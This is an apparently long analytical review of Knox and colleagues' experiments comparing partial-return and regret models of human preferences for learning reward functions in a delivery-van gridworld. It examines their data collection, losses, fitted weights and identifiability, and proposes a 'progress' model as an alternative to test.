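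In the other kind, both vans finished the trip but one finished sooner. Knox and colleagues took a clip that ended the trip, removed its first move, and added an empty step after the ending to keep the length at three. They made another version by removing two moves and adding two empty steps, then paired each new version with the original.

Comparisons between early and late finishes address the problem of the unknown constant. As described earlier, adding the same amount to every reward leaves partial return's predictions unchanged. Suppose a van drives over two cells of white road and then reaches the destination, and the algorithm is considering a reward function in which every real move earns $c$ more than it should. The empty steps always earn 0.

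| Clip | True partial return | Partial return with the extra $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three moves to the destination | 48 | $48 + 3c$ |
| Two moves, then one empty step | 49 | $49 + 2c$ |
| One move, then two empty steps | 50 | $50 + c$ |

The two-move clip scores $1 - c$ higher than the three-move clip, so people's choices between them now provide evidence about $c$. With the true rewards, partial return predicts that 73% will choose the shorter clip. If $c$ were 2, so that white road earned +1 per move, it would predict 27%. In the original pairs, both clips contained the same number of real moves, so $c$ cancelled. It also cancels when one van finishes on its third move and the other is still driving, so a van has to finish earlier than that for the choice to provide evidence about $c$.

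Adding these pairs favored partial return in another way. All three vans in the table drive perfectly, so each clip has zero regret and the regret model predicts an even split. Its loss on any comparison between them is therefore 0.693, whatever people answer. If people tend to prefer the van that is nearly at its destination, the partial return model can get a lower loss on these pairs.

Knox and colleagues report 1,437 pairs from the original stage and 311 from the added one, which add up to 1,748 rather than the total of 1,812. The text published in 2024 has the same figures. Repeated pairs can't explain the difference, because the whole dataset has only 1,245 unique pairs, so the 1,437 must already include repeats.

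The 64 missing answers may be due to a reporting error in the second figure, 311. The added stage would need 375 answers to complete the total. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report exactly 375, from 8 people, for the second stage of a control condition in their follow-up study. The simplest explanation is that the control condition reused the 2022 data and 311 is wrong. If so, the data added to help partial return came from only 8 of the 50 participants.

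After seeing disappointing results, the researchers collected more data to help the model they were arguing against. Collecting data this way is often a reason for suspicion, but here it makes the comparison more credible because it favored the opposing model. Because of the added data, the final mixture of pairs was chosen partly to suit one learning algorithm and partly to cover the chart.

### Whether the training favoured regret

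Participants were taught the rewards, but the algorithm was not given them, so its results could be checked against a known answer. Knox and colleagues describe this design as common in research on learning from human judgments. Its drawback is that participants judged on behalf of an imaginary delivery business instead of saying what they wanted for themselves. Everyone received the same fee, so the dollars in the game did not affect their pay.

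A more serious worry is that the training may have taught people to choose by regret. The instructions told them to maximise the vehicle's financial outcome, and in the practice trips they drove it themselves, looking for profitable routes. After several minutes of trying to avoid mistakes, they may well have looked for mistakes in the clips that followed, and regret measures those mistakes.

However, an instruction to maximise profit could also lead people to use models other than regret. Someone who took it literally could add up the dollars in each clip and choose the larger total, which is partial return. That would be easier here than in most tasks, because each clip has only three moves and the participant has just learned every price. Someone who also considered how much the van could still earn would be using expected return. The dollar amounts alone may even have encouraged people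 to use partial return.

The practice trips seem more likely to have biased the comparison. After driving whole trips on the same map, participants knew where the destination was and what usually happened next. This would encourage them to think about what would happen after a clip ended, which favours every model that uses state values. It is less clear that the practice would make them subtract the value of the starting position, as regret requires.

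The comprehension test came after the choices, so it can't have influenced them. It could have selected people who thought about the game in terms of profit, but a wrong answer about the goal lost them at most one point out of seven, so nobody failed for that alone. The training told people to find the best route, but Knox and colleagues chose a map on which people often couldn't recognise it, which limits how far the training could have pushed them toward regret.

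The worry remains, though, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in their later experiments that both training and the wording of the question can shift people's choices toward a chosen preference model. In his slides, Knox illustrates the general method with the question "Which shows better behavior?", which invites a judgment of the driving more directly than "Which path do you prefer?" The slides don't establish which wording the participants saw, so anyone repeating the study should take it from the released interface.

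A useful addition would be a second group that learned the same prices and rules but was not told to maximise profit and took no practice trips. If both groups chose alike, the objection would be much weaker. If they didn't, the 2022 data would still describe people trained to pursue a known objective, but would be a poor guide to how people given only a sentence or two of instructions compare clips.

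## Which model predicts the choices

Regret predicted the 1,812 answers better than partial return did, and the logistic-linear model predicted them better than either. In the 2024 version of the study, Knox and colleagues compared the models by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the answers into ten parts, fitted each model on nine, and computed its loss on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been tested on once.

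Every model used the taught reward function. Knox and colleagues fitted only the scaling factor for partial return and regret, and three weights for the logistic-linear model. They fitted the models without the test answers, so the logistic-linear model's two extra parameters gave it no automatic advantage.

| Model | Numbers fitted | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
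| Coin flip | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 1 | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 1 | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Logistic-linear | 3 | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's answers. For all three models, this value is much closer to 0.5 (a coin flip) than to 1 (certainty).

These probabilities aren't success rates, though. If a model gave one clip in every pair a 74% chance of being chosen, and people did choose that clip 74% of the time, its loss would be 0.573, the same as regret's. The equivalent figures are 69% for partial return and 76% for the logistic-linear model. The real models are more confident about some pairs than others, but these figures give an idea of how much the models differ.

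The gap between regret and partial return is only 0.047 per answer, but it adds up to about 85 over the whole dataset. The regret model therefore makes the full set of answers roughly $10^{37}$ times as probable as the partial return model does. This would be overwhelming evidence if the answers were independent, but they came from only 50 people, who gave about 36 each. Knox and colleagues report no margin of error for the gap.

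### Random answers

Knox and colleagues also fitted all three models with a constant rate of random answers, starting the search for that rate from 1%, 10% and 50%. To their surprise, each model's loss was unchanged to three decimal places even in its best result.

Participant filtering may explain it. Such a rate mainly limits how much absurd choices add to a model's loss. Suppose two vans start from the same cell, 10 moves from the destination, and one drives straight toward it for three moves while the other hits a sheep on its third move. With the fitted logistic-linear weights, choosing the crash would have a loss of about 31. That one choice would raise the average loss over the whole dataset by 0.017, more than a third of the gap between regret and partial return.

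Knox and colleagues had already removed 58 people for low test scores and 35 more for preferring a collision with a sheep. This left fewer absurd answers that a random-answer rate could account for, so the result is a poor guide to data from unfiltered participants.

### How low the loss could go

A loss of 0 is unlikely here because people click carelessly and disagree with one another. Hatgis-Kessell provides a rough benchmark in *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, which describes two further groups who judged clips from the same delivery task with extra numbers on the screen. One group saw each clip's regret and its start and end values, and the other saw each clip's partial return. Nobody told either group to use the numbers.

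| Participants saw | Loss of partial return | Loss of regret |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers (the 1,812 answers) | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Partial return | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Regret | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Even when the screen showed each clip's regret, the regret model's loss was 0.44, which means it typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 0.64. So some of the models' error probably has nothing to do with whether people can work out regret. But the loss was much higher, at 0.57, when people weren't shown regret, so they seem either to estimate it badly or to care about something else as well. The losses alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

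In the middle row, people saw only partial return, but regret predicted their answers almost as well as partial return did. The two scores often favour the same clip, so one model can have a decent loss even when people are using the other.

### Holding partial return fixed

The loss comparison relies on the logistic curve and on a fitted scale. If people's choices follow a different curve, a model could have a high loss even though people use its score to choose. Knox and colleagues also ran a test that avoids both assumptions.

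They took only the pairs in which the first clip's partial return was exactly 1 lower than the second's. If people chose by partial return alone, the chance of choosing the first clip would be the same in all these pairs, whatever the shape of the curve.

This set includes the roadblock pair from the previous section, in which one van crosses a roadblock on the best route while another shuffles back and forth on a clear road. In another pair with the same gap in partial return, the first van might cross a roadblock while driving away from the destination, and the second might drive toward it on a clear road. Partial return predicts equal support for the first van in both pairs, even though its state value rises in the first pair and falls in the second.

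Knox and colleagues tested whether people chose the first clip more often the more its change in state value exceeded the second clip's. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no tendency either way. They repeated the test on pairs in which the first clip's partial return was 2 lower than the second's. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both sets, with $p < 0.0001$.

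Suppose the change in state value favours the first clip in half of the pairs and the second clip in the other half. The correlation would be 0.3 if people chose the first clip in 65% of the pairs where the change favours it and 35% of the rest. This is a moderate effect that the partial return model cannot account for.

The test still uses the taught reward, which determines both the partial returns and the state values. It also covers only a small part of the data, because only gaps of −1 and −2 had more than 30 answers and included both informative pairs in which regret favoured the first clip and ones in which it favoured the second. The $p$-value, like the likelihood ratio, is easier to trust if answers from the same person are independent.

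For the rest of the data, Knox and colleagues rely on the chart they used to select the pairs, with each point coloured by how often people chose the first clip. The colour would change only along the partial-return axis if people used partial return, and along the diagonal if they used regret. Knox and colleagues judged by eye that the pattern was closer to the diagonal.

The correlation and the chart are evidence against partial return as the whole explanation, but they are weaker evidence for regret in particular. Change in state value depends on both the start and end states, so a person who cared only about where the van ended up, or who just liked to see it get closer to its destination, could also produce a positive correlation.

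### What the fitted weights imply

The logistic-linear model gives start-state value and end-state value separate weights. Averaged over the ten fits, the weights were −0.18 for start-state value, 0.34 for partial return and 0.32 for end-state value. They determine the strength of a preference as well as its direction. With everything else equal, one extra dollar earned during a clip raises the predicted chance of choosing it from 50% to 58%, and ten extra dollars raise it to 97%.

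Dividing by the largest weight makes the comparison with the named models easier.

| | Start-state value | Partial return | End-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |

People gave the end state almost as much weight as regret requires, but they gave the start state only about half the weight it requires. Knox and colleagues point out that the fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return. The weights are also almost exactly halfway between regret and expected return. Regret is the better of the two named models that Knox and colleagues compared on these answers, but the loss table doesn't include expected return, so it can't show whether regret would have beaten that model too.

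The difference matters for segments D and E from earlier. Regret favours D, the perfect drive that ends farther from the destination, at any scale. The fitted weights give

$$-0.18\,(41-47) + 0.34\,(-3+3) + 0.32\,(44-48) = 1.08 + 0 - 1.28 = -0.20$$

so they predict a slight preference for E, the van that drove worse but was nearly there. The same calculation can be done for other pairs.

| First clip | Second clip | Regret favours | Fitted chance of choosing the first |
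|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses a roadblock on the best route | Shuffles on a clear road, from an equally good start | the first | 0.78 |
| D: perfect driving, 10 moves away to 7 | E: one mistake, 4 moves away to 3 | the first | 0.45 |
| Perfect driving from 3 moves away to the destination | Perfect driving, 10 moves away to 7 | neither | 0.88 |

In the last row, both vans drive perfectly, yet the fitted model strongly favours the one that finishes. A little over half of this preference comes from the low weight on the start state. The rest comes from the end-state weight, which is only 6% below 1 but applies to an end state worth 44, so it gives a sizeable advantage to the van that has already collected its $50. In a task with one large reward at the end, weights that look nearly right can still give predictions quite different from the regret model's.

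People may half-count the starting position because they pay less attention to it than to what happens next. They may also estimate its value poorly. When people misjudge a quantity, a model that uses its true value will usually give it too small a weight. However, a clip ends only three moves after it starts, so unless the trip is over, the end should be about as hard to value as the start. Poor estimates alone should therefore shrink both weights, but the end-state weight hardly shrank. The half-sized weight could also come from pooling people who fully allowed for the start with people who ignored it.

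The early-finish pairs that Knox and colleagues added to help partial return may also have contributed. Regret gives both clips in these pairs the same score if the driving is perfect, so anyone who chose the shorter clip moved the start weight toward 0. The size of the shift depends on how many people chose the shorter clip, which the published averages don't show.

### What could have tilted the comparison

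"Same" answers raise every model's loss. Each has a loss of at least 0.693, so if a fifth of the answers were "same", even perfect predictions on the rest would leave an average loss of at least 0.139. The loss on a "same" answer is higher when the model is more confident, reaching 1.12 if it gives one clip an 88% chance. These answers would favour partial return if people mostly gave them when two clips earned the same amount, and regret if people mostly gave them when two vans drove equally well. Either is possible, and researchers could check using the released data.

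Oversampling pairs on which regret and partial return conflict probably made the difference in loss, 0.047, larger than it would be on ordinary pairs. But it didn't determine which model would better predict people's choices on the conflicting pairs.

Pairs with one finished and one unfinished trip are harder to assess. In the last row of the table above, the partial return gap is 51. If nine out of ten people chose the van that finished, partial return would need a scale of about 0.043 to match them. At that scale, it predicts only 51% for a one-dollar difference between two unfinished trips, so no single scale suits both kinds of pair. The regret model avoids this conflict because it predicts 50% for pairs with one finished trip at any scale. But if nearly everybody chose the van that finished, partial return could predict those choices almost perfectly, while the regret model's loss on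 them would stay at 0.693. The pairs that Knox and colleagues added to help partial return learn rewards could therefore have hurt or helped it in the loss comparison.

Models that make different predictions can have the same average loss. A model that gave a probability of 1 to the choice people made in 190 cases, and 0.5 in the other 1,620 or so, would have a loss of 0.620, the same as partial return. Separate losses for finished, unfinished and mixed pairs would be more informative than the overall average. The problem with large gaps also comes from the logistic curve, an assumption that Hatgis-Kessell says researchers have barely investigated.

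The regret model uses state values computed for a perfect planner. This should make its predictions less accurate, because participants often couldn't find the best route, but it still predicted their choices better.

But its success doesn't show that people had the optimal values in mind. Any rough estimate that rises as the van nears its destination would be correlated with those values, so people may have used their own estimates, as in the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy. Asking participants how much they expected each van to go on to earn would have allowed a test of that model and shown whether the start weight was still only half of what regret predicts.

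All the losses also assume that people learned the taught reward, and if they didn't, the results could favour regret. When two vans each make three moves without finishing, the basic cost of driving is the same for both, so their partial returns can differ only because of brick, coins and roadblocks. Someone who forgot those prices but added up everything else would see a tie where the taught prices predict a preference. Their choices would count against partial return even though they were using it. They would count less against regret, because the wasted moves in a bad clip still cost money without the forgotten prices.

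However, forgetting alone can't easily explain the result of the correlation test. A person who remembers only the basic cost of each move and adds it up has no reason to favour the van whose state value rose. Partial return could produce that result only if people had replaced the taught reward with their own, in which each move toward the destination is rewarded in itself. This is less likely for the 50 people who passed the comprehension test, but still possible. If their own reward matched the optimal advantage, no analysis of the choices could distinguish them from people who used regret.

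## Which model recovers the taught reward

Regret predicts people's choices a little better than partial return does, but people who use a preference model to train a van care about how it drives, which a small difference in loss might not affect. Knox and colleagues therefore learned reward functions from the human choices under each model and scored the resulting driving by the taught reward.

### From choices to a score

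They took these steps for each preference model and each set of choices:

1. Search for the six rewards (white road, brick, coin, roadblock, destination and sheep) that give the choices the lowest cross-entropy loss under the model.
2. Find the best policy under those rewards by value iteration, a standard method that updates each cell's value from its neighbours' values until the numbers settle. If several moves are equally good, the policy picks one at random.
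3. Calculate how much taught reward this policy earns on average when every cell is equally likely as the start.

To make the results easier to compare, Knox and colleagues rescaled the average from the third step:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{V^{\pi} - V^{U}}{V^{*} - V^{U}}$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is what the learned policy earns, $V^{U}$ is what a van earns by moving at random, and $V^{*}$ is the most any policy can earn. Random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, but scores have no lower limit. The formula they print, which Knox and colleagues repeat in their 2023 paper, divides by $V^{*}$ alone. This must be a slip, because they also state that an optimal policy scores 1, which is true under the printed formula only if random driving earns exactly 0.

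They call a policy near-optimal if it scores above 0.9. If the best van earned 40 per trip and a random one lost 36, a van would need to earn a little over 32 to pass. It could make several one-dollar mistakes, such as crossing brick when going around would have been cheaper, and still pass. Passing mostly means that the van makes its deliveries by a sensible route.

### Estimating regret during the search

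Partial return is easy to compute for any candidate reward function, because the algorithm adds up the candidate rewards along each clip. Computing regret also requires the optimal values under the candidate, which change whenever the candidate does. Recomputing them for the whole map at each of thousands of training steps would be slow.

Knox and colleagues avoided this with *successor features*, which are forecasts of what a van will run into if it follows a given policy. For the delivery game, they are the expected numbers of white cells, brick cells, coins, roadblocks, destinations and sheep. If the vector $\phi$ lists what happens on one move and $w$ lists the six rewards, the reward for that move is $\phi \cdot w$, and

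$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

The forecast $\psi$ doesn't depend on the rewards, so the algorithm can compute it once and reuse it for every candidate $w$.

Suppose two stored policies take different routes from the same cell. Before delivering, one crosses three cells of brick and the other crosses five cells of white road.

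| Candidate rewards | Through the brick | Around by white road | Estimated state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White −1, brick −2, destination 50 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| White −1, brick −1.5, destination 50 | 45.5 | 45 | 45.5 |

The estimate of $V^*$ at a cell is the highest value that any stored policy achieves from there, and $Q^*$ is estimated the same way. In practice the algorithm uses a weighted average that strongly favours the best policy, because a strict maximum is awkward for gradient-based search. No stored policy can beat the optimal one, so the maximum is never too high, but it is too low if every stored policy is poor for the current candidate. Estimated regret is the difference between two such estimates, so it can be too high or too low, and can even be negative.

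To build the stored set, Knox and colleagues drew random rewards from a list of nine numbers between −50 and 50, found the best policy for each draw, and kept the policy if it was new. They stopped after 300 draws in a row produced no new policy. They then removed any policy that was also optimal for the taught reward, since nobody in a real application would already have such a policy. This left 70 reward functions to supply the policies. The algorithm could still learn a reward function outside this set, and value iteration could find a policy outside it.

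The estimates made the regret model's loss repeatedly fall and then jump during training, so Knox and colleagues kept the reward function with the lowest loss. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate for both models on artificial choices from the same delivery map. In practice, this tuning would require knowing the true rewards, so both models' scores may be somewhat optimistic.

### How many choices each model needs

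Knox and colleagues shuffled the 1,812 answers and divided them into equal sets, starting with a single set and then increasing the number. They ran both algorithms on every set.

| Number of sets | Choices per set | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,812 | both near-optimal, regret higher | not tested |
| 2 | 906 | both near-optimal, regret higher in both sets | not tested |
| 5 | about 362 | both always near-optimal, regret higher in all 5 | 0.043 |
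| 10 | about 181 | both always near-optimal, regret higher in 7 | 0.028 |
| 20 | about 91 | regret near-optimal more often | 0.007 |
| 50 | about 36 | regret near-optimal more often | 0.003 |
| 100 | about 18 | regret near-optimal more often | 0.076 |

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two models' scores by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly favor one model. Before running the test, Knox and colleagues raised any score below −1 to −1, so that all vans that did disastrously would count as about equally bad.

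The result for five sets is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.043 suggests. An exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, even if one model wins every comparison. The 0.043 matches a common approximation that is unreliable for so few pairs. The result for ten sets remains significant under the exact test, and the three sets in which the regret model didn't win had the three smallest differences.

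With about 180 choices, roughly what five participants provided, partial return was good enough on this map every time. Regret's practical advantage here is that it more often works with less data. That matters little when each choice costs a few cents, but it matters more when a specialist has to judge every clip. Knox and colleagues also found that learning with regret took more computing time.

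The regret model also matched or beat the expected-return model at every training-set size. This adds to the loss comparison, where the fitted weights lay about halfway between the two models. Knox and colleagues say these results also cover the logistic-linear model, but their captions mention only expected return. It is therefore unclear whether the logistic-linear model, which best predicted people's choices, also learned good rewards.

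### Driving on other maps

A reward function can produce good driving on one map even if some of the rewards it assigns are wrong. For example, an error in the reward for coins may not matter if the best routes never come near a coin. Knox and colleagues therefore tested the learned reward functions on 100 other grids with the same taught reward.

The two models did about equally well when the learning data came in 1, 2, 10 or 100 sets, and regret did better with 5, 20 or 50. The largest differences were at 5 and 20 sets, where partial return failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as regret. On the original map, both models had succeeded with all 5 sets, so the new maps revealed errors that the original had not. But none of the differences was statistically significant ($p > 0.2$ at every size), and Knox and colleagues say they can't claim that regret is superior here.

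The test had little power at some sizes because each learned reward function contributed one average over the 100 grids, so five sets gave only five pairs of averages. The procedure for generating the grids also doesn't include brick, so the test apparently never checked whether either model had learned the penalty for brick.

### A score of −12.7

Knox and colleagues had 1,437 choices before they collected the extra data. When learning from all of these choices, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7.

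A van that drove straight into a sheep would probably have scored much better than −12.7. To lose that much, a van has to keep driving and never finish. Knox and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 to keep such totals finite, so paying 1 per move forever costs 1,000. With plausible returns for the best and the random van, such as 40 and −36, the endless drive would score exactly this badly:

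$$\frac{-1000 - (-36)}{40 - (-36)} \approx -12.7$$

This happens because partial return can't determine the constant added to every reward. Adding 2 to every reward changes the reward per move from −1 to 1 and the destination's reward from 50 to 52.

| | −1 per move | +1 per move |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of three moves on a clear road | −3 | 3 |
| Clip of three moves, one over a roadblock | −4 | 2 |
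| Predicted share choosing the clear road | 73% | 73% |
| Total for delivering from 4 moves away | about 47 | about 55 |
| Total for driving around forever | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The predicted choices stay the same, but the best policy changes from delivering to never delivering. Since every constant fits the choices equally well, which one the algorithm finds depends on where its search starts and how it proceeds.

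A much smaller error can do the same damage. Under the taught reward, a van that shuttles between a white cell with a coin and a plain white cell earns 0 and −1 in turn. If the algorithm adds 0.6 to every reward, the van earns 0.6 and −0.4, an average gain of 0.1 per move. Over an endless drive this is worth about 100, roughly twice as much as a delivery. A large error in the other direction is also harmful, because each move then loses so much reward that the van may do better by hitting a nearby sheep than by driving to a distant destination.

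The regret model doesn't have this problem, because the constant changes which actions count as mistakes. If each move earned 1, every cell would have a value of about 1,000, and driving away from the destination would not count as a mistake. The regret model would then predict that people choose a clip of a van driving toward the destination as often as one of a van driving away. If people mostly choose the van driving toward it, this candidate reward has a higher loss than the taught reward, so the algorithm can reject it even when both clips have the same number of moves.

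### Repairing partial return

Clips that end early give the partial return model the missing information because the constant no longer cancels when one van makes fewer real moves than the other.

Knox and colleagues checked that these clips were responsible for the improvement. When they removed only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset, they got the same two scores as before, −12.7 and 0.999. The other pairs they had added, which compared a finished trip with an unfinished one, were not enough to improve the results of partial return.

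The repair works because the algorithm sets the value of each empty step after the end of a trip to 0. This information about the task doesn't come from the choices, and participants may not share the assumption. Suppose they imagine that a van that has finished goes on to another job worth 2 per step. A van that finishes one move sooner then looks better by 3 instead of 1. An algorithm that values the empty step at 0 can fit this preference only by subtracting 2 from the reward for every real move, which makes white road worth −3 and brick −4. Crossing three cells of brick would then total −12 and going around over five white cells would total −15, so the van would cross the brick. Under the taught reward, the totals are −6 and −5, so it should go around.

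Other researchers had noticed the unknown constant and dealt with it in other ways. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards. Researchers also often force every episode to have the same length, so that the constant adds the same total to every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. Knox and colleagues object that these fixes also favour some policies over others, usually without any stated reason. In their 2023 simulations, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, adding steps after the end of an episode reduced the bias toward or away from finishing but didn't reliably remove it.

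### What unlimited choices would reveal

The failure at −12.7 could have happened even if all 50 participants had chosen exactly by partial return. It is a failure of identifiability, so a better algorithm or more choices of the same kind wouldn't help.

Regret is provably identifiable because the choices determine which actions are optimal. With unlimited choices between every pair of clips of a given length, one can rank the clips by regret. Those at the top have a regret of 0, which happens only if every action in them is optimal. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these clips, because a clip can start with that action and continue optimally. The actions in the top clips are therefore all the optimal actions in each state, and they determine all the optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces the choices must have the same optimal policies.

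The proof requires only that people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal, so the curve doesn't have to be logistic. But it guarantees the right policies only for the map on which people judged the clips, because two reward functions with the same best driving on one map can have different best driving on another.

No such argument works for partial return, because the highest partial return doesn't identify the best actions. Suppose a van can finish by a shortcut with a reward of −10 or by a detour of two moves, and people comparing single moves always prefer the one with the higher reward. They prefer each detour move to the shortcut whether its reward is −4 or −6. But the van should take the detour if each move's reward is −4, for a total of −8, and the shortcut if it is −6, because the detour then totals −12. Noise in people's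 choices could help here, as it could with the gamble, but Knox and colleagues are reluctant to rely on it, because the algorithm would then be learning from the exact pattern of people's errors.

If people choose between one-move clips by partial return, the discount factor also can't be inferred from their choices, because partial return scores a single move by its immediate reward whatever the factor is. Yet the best policy can depend on the factor. An agent that can have a reward of 1 now or 2 on the next move should wait if the factor is 0.9 and take the 1 if it is 0.4. Discounted regret depends on the factor even for a single move, so unlimited choices made by regret would still be enough to determine the best policy.

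### Replacing people with formulas

A model can score well on human choices for several reasons. It may describe people well, or its algorithm may happen to work well on this map. Choices made roughly as one model assumes may also give the algorithm more information than choices made roughly as another assumes. Tests on artificial choices help separate these causes, because the experimenters know exactly how each choice was made.

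Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery grids of different sizes and with different rewards. For each grid they made clips, each with a random start and three random moves. In the matched test, each of the two algorithms learned from choices generated by the preference model it was based on. The table shows how many of the 100 grids each model reached near-optimal performance on, calculated from their reported counts.

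| Number of choices | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

They don't say whether these counts come from noisy or noiseless choices, but the regret model did better at every size with both kinds. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 12 of 14 comparisons. The two exceptions used only three choices.

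A likely reason for regret's lead here is that each choice made by regret carries information about more of the map. Three random moves usually don't reach the destination, so a choice by partial return usually gives no information about the destination's reward. That reward still affects choices by regret, because it changes the value of every cell from which the van should drive to the destination. The lead can't come from describing people better, since no people took part.

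Longer clips should then help partial return. In a further test on 30 grids, its success rate rose clearly with clip length, while regret's rose little or not at all. With noiseless choices and clips of 20 moves, the two models performed similarly, with partial return sometimes slightly ahead. Participants in the human study judged clips of only three moves, which puts partial return at a disadvantage, so its results there may be a poor guide to how it would do with clips of 20 moves or more.

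Knox and colleagues also tried tasks that involve chance. On 5-by-5 grids, a van could finish at a safe cell for a reward of 50 or at a risky cell that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. They used ten grids for each pair of risky rewards and 3,000 choices per grid.

| Risky cell pays | Average payoff | Regret succeeds | Partial return succeeds, noiseless choices | Partial return succeeds, noisy choices |
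|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The third row tests little, because the safe and risky cells are worth almost the same. The second and fourth rows repeat the problem of the earlier gamble: partial return ranks the outcomes in the same order in both, yet the van should gamble only in the second row. Noise barely helps to distinguish the two tasks when the gaps are 50 or more, because the worse clip is almost never chosen. An algorithm that can't distinguish them should get one right and the other wrong, as happened with noisy choices. With noiseless choices the algorithm failed at both, which the ranking alone doesn't explain.

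In the mismatched test, Knox and colleagues generated choices with one model and learned from them with the other, again on 100 deterministic grids. Each algorithm did best with choices generated by its own model, and the regret algorithm learning from regret-generated choices did best overall. Assuming partial return when choices followed regret did less harm than the reverse.

The partial return algorithm beat the regret algorithm when the artificial choices followed partial return, so the regret algorithm does not work better regardless of how choices are made. Its better results with small sets of human choices therefore support the earlier finding that these participants' choices were closer to regret than to partial return.

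The same results also suggest that the regret algorithm is more sensitive to a wrong assumption about how people choose. Knox and colleagues are not worried by this, because people don't seem to choose by partial return. It would matter more if researchers trained participants to choose that way, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later did. It could also matter for people who follow neither model exactly. The participants in the delivery study seemed to give the starting position only half the weight that regret requires, and the mismatched test doesn't show how much that kind of error affects the recovered reward.

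## Progress toward the goal and other simple rules

The algorithm that Knox and colleagues built computes regret using an estimate of the most the van can earn from each cell it visits. A person comparing two clips in a few seconds is unlikely to work that out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants to choose by regret in stages, starting with the score so far, then the most the van could still earn from its last cell, and then the sum of the two. Participants calculated the second and third quantities for three paths each, with feedback, and practised choosing before the real questions began. Untrained people whose choices fit regret may well be using an easier rule that gives similar answers.

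An obvious candidate is progress, or how much nearer the van is to its destination at the end of a clip than at the start. If $d(s)$ is the number of moves on the shortest route from $s$ to the destination, then

$$\text{progress}(\sigma) = d(s_0) - d(s_n)$$

A person can estimate this by looking at the map, without remembering a single price.

### When progress and regret are the same

If every move before the last costs 1, a cell is worth $51 - d(s)$, as it was for segments D and E, and a clip of $n$ moves that doesn't finish the trip has a partial return of $-n$. Its regret is

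$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \big[51 - d(s_0)\big] + n - \big[51 - d(s_n)\big] = n - \text{progress}(\sigma)$$

Both clips in a pair have the same number of moves, so $n$ cancels when their regrets are subtracted. The gap in progress therefore equals the gap in regret, so the two models predict the same probability. In the pair used to introduce the van, for example, the clips make progress of 2 and −2 and have regrets of 0 and 4, so both gaps are 4.

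Knox and colleagues point to tasks where the agent has to reach a goal quickly as ones where regret and partial return predict different choices. But if every move has the same penalty, regret and progress always predict the same choice between clips that end before the agent reaches the goal, so an experiment using only such clips can't show which of the two better explains people's choices.

### How prices separate them

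Brick, coins and roadblocks can break the tie. Let $x(s)$ be how much less the best trip from $s$ earns than $51 - d(s)$. It is positive if brick or roadblocks make the trip more expensive, and coins can make it negative. Let $e$ be the extra cost within the clip, meaning how far its partial return falls below $-n$. For an unfinished clip,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = n - \text{progress}(\sigma) + \big[e + x(s_n) - x(s_0)\big]$$

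The bracket is often 0 even when the van pays extra. In the earlier roadblock pair, one van crosses a roadblock on the best route while another shuffles back and forth on a clear road. The first van pays 1 extra during the clip, but the bracket is 0 because the best route from its starting point includes that charge and the best route from its end point doesn't. The first clip has progress of 3 and regret of 0, and the second has progress of −1 and regret of 4. The pair distinguishes regret from partial return very well, but it can't distinguish regret from progress because both favor the first van.

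A conflict requires a map on which the shortest route doesn't earn the most. Suppose the destination lies just behind a strip of brick three cells deep, with a white road alongside. Driving straight across the brick earns 44, and going around it earns 45 but takes two more moves. Each clip shows the first three moves.

| | Across the brick | Around by white road |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from the destination, start and end | 4, then 1 | 4, then 3 |
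| Progress | 3 | 1 |
| Partial return | −6 | −3 |
| End-state value | 50 | 48 |
| Regret | 1 | 0 |

With unscaled scores, the progress model predicts that 88% of people will choose the van on the brick, and the regret model predicts 27%. Changing the scale would change both figures, but the first would stay above 50% and the second below it.

### Pairs that would decide between them

No published experiment seems to have tested progress against regret on people's choices. Knox and colleagues didn't include progress among the models they fitted to the 1,812 answers in their dataset. Since the answers and the map are public, anybody could compute each clip's progress, fit one scaling factor and compare the loss with regret's 0.573. How much the comparison would show depends on how many pairs resemble the brick pair and how many resemble the roadblock pair.

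Those data probably exclude people who judged segments only by progress toward the destination. Such a person would sometimes prefer a segment in which the van hits a sheep, because the van still gets closer to its destination. Knox and colleagues removed participants who preferred the collision, which was a sensible way to filter out inattentive people.

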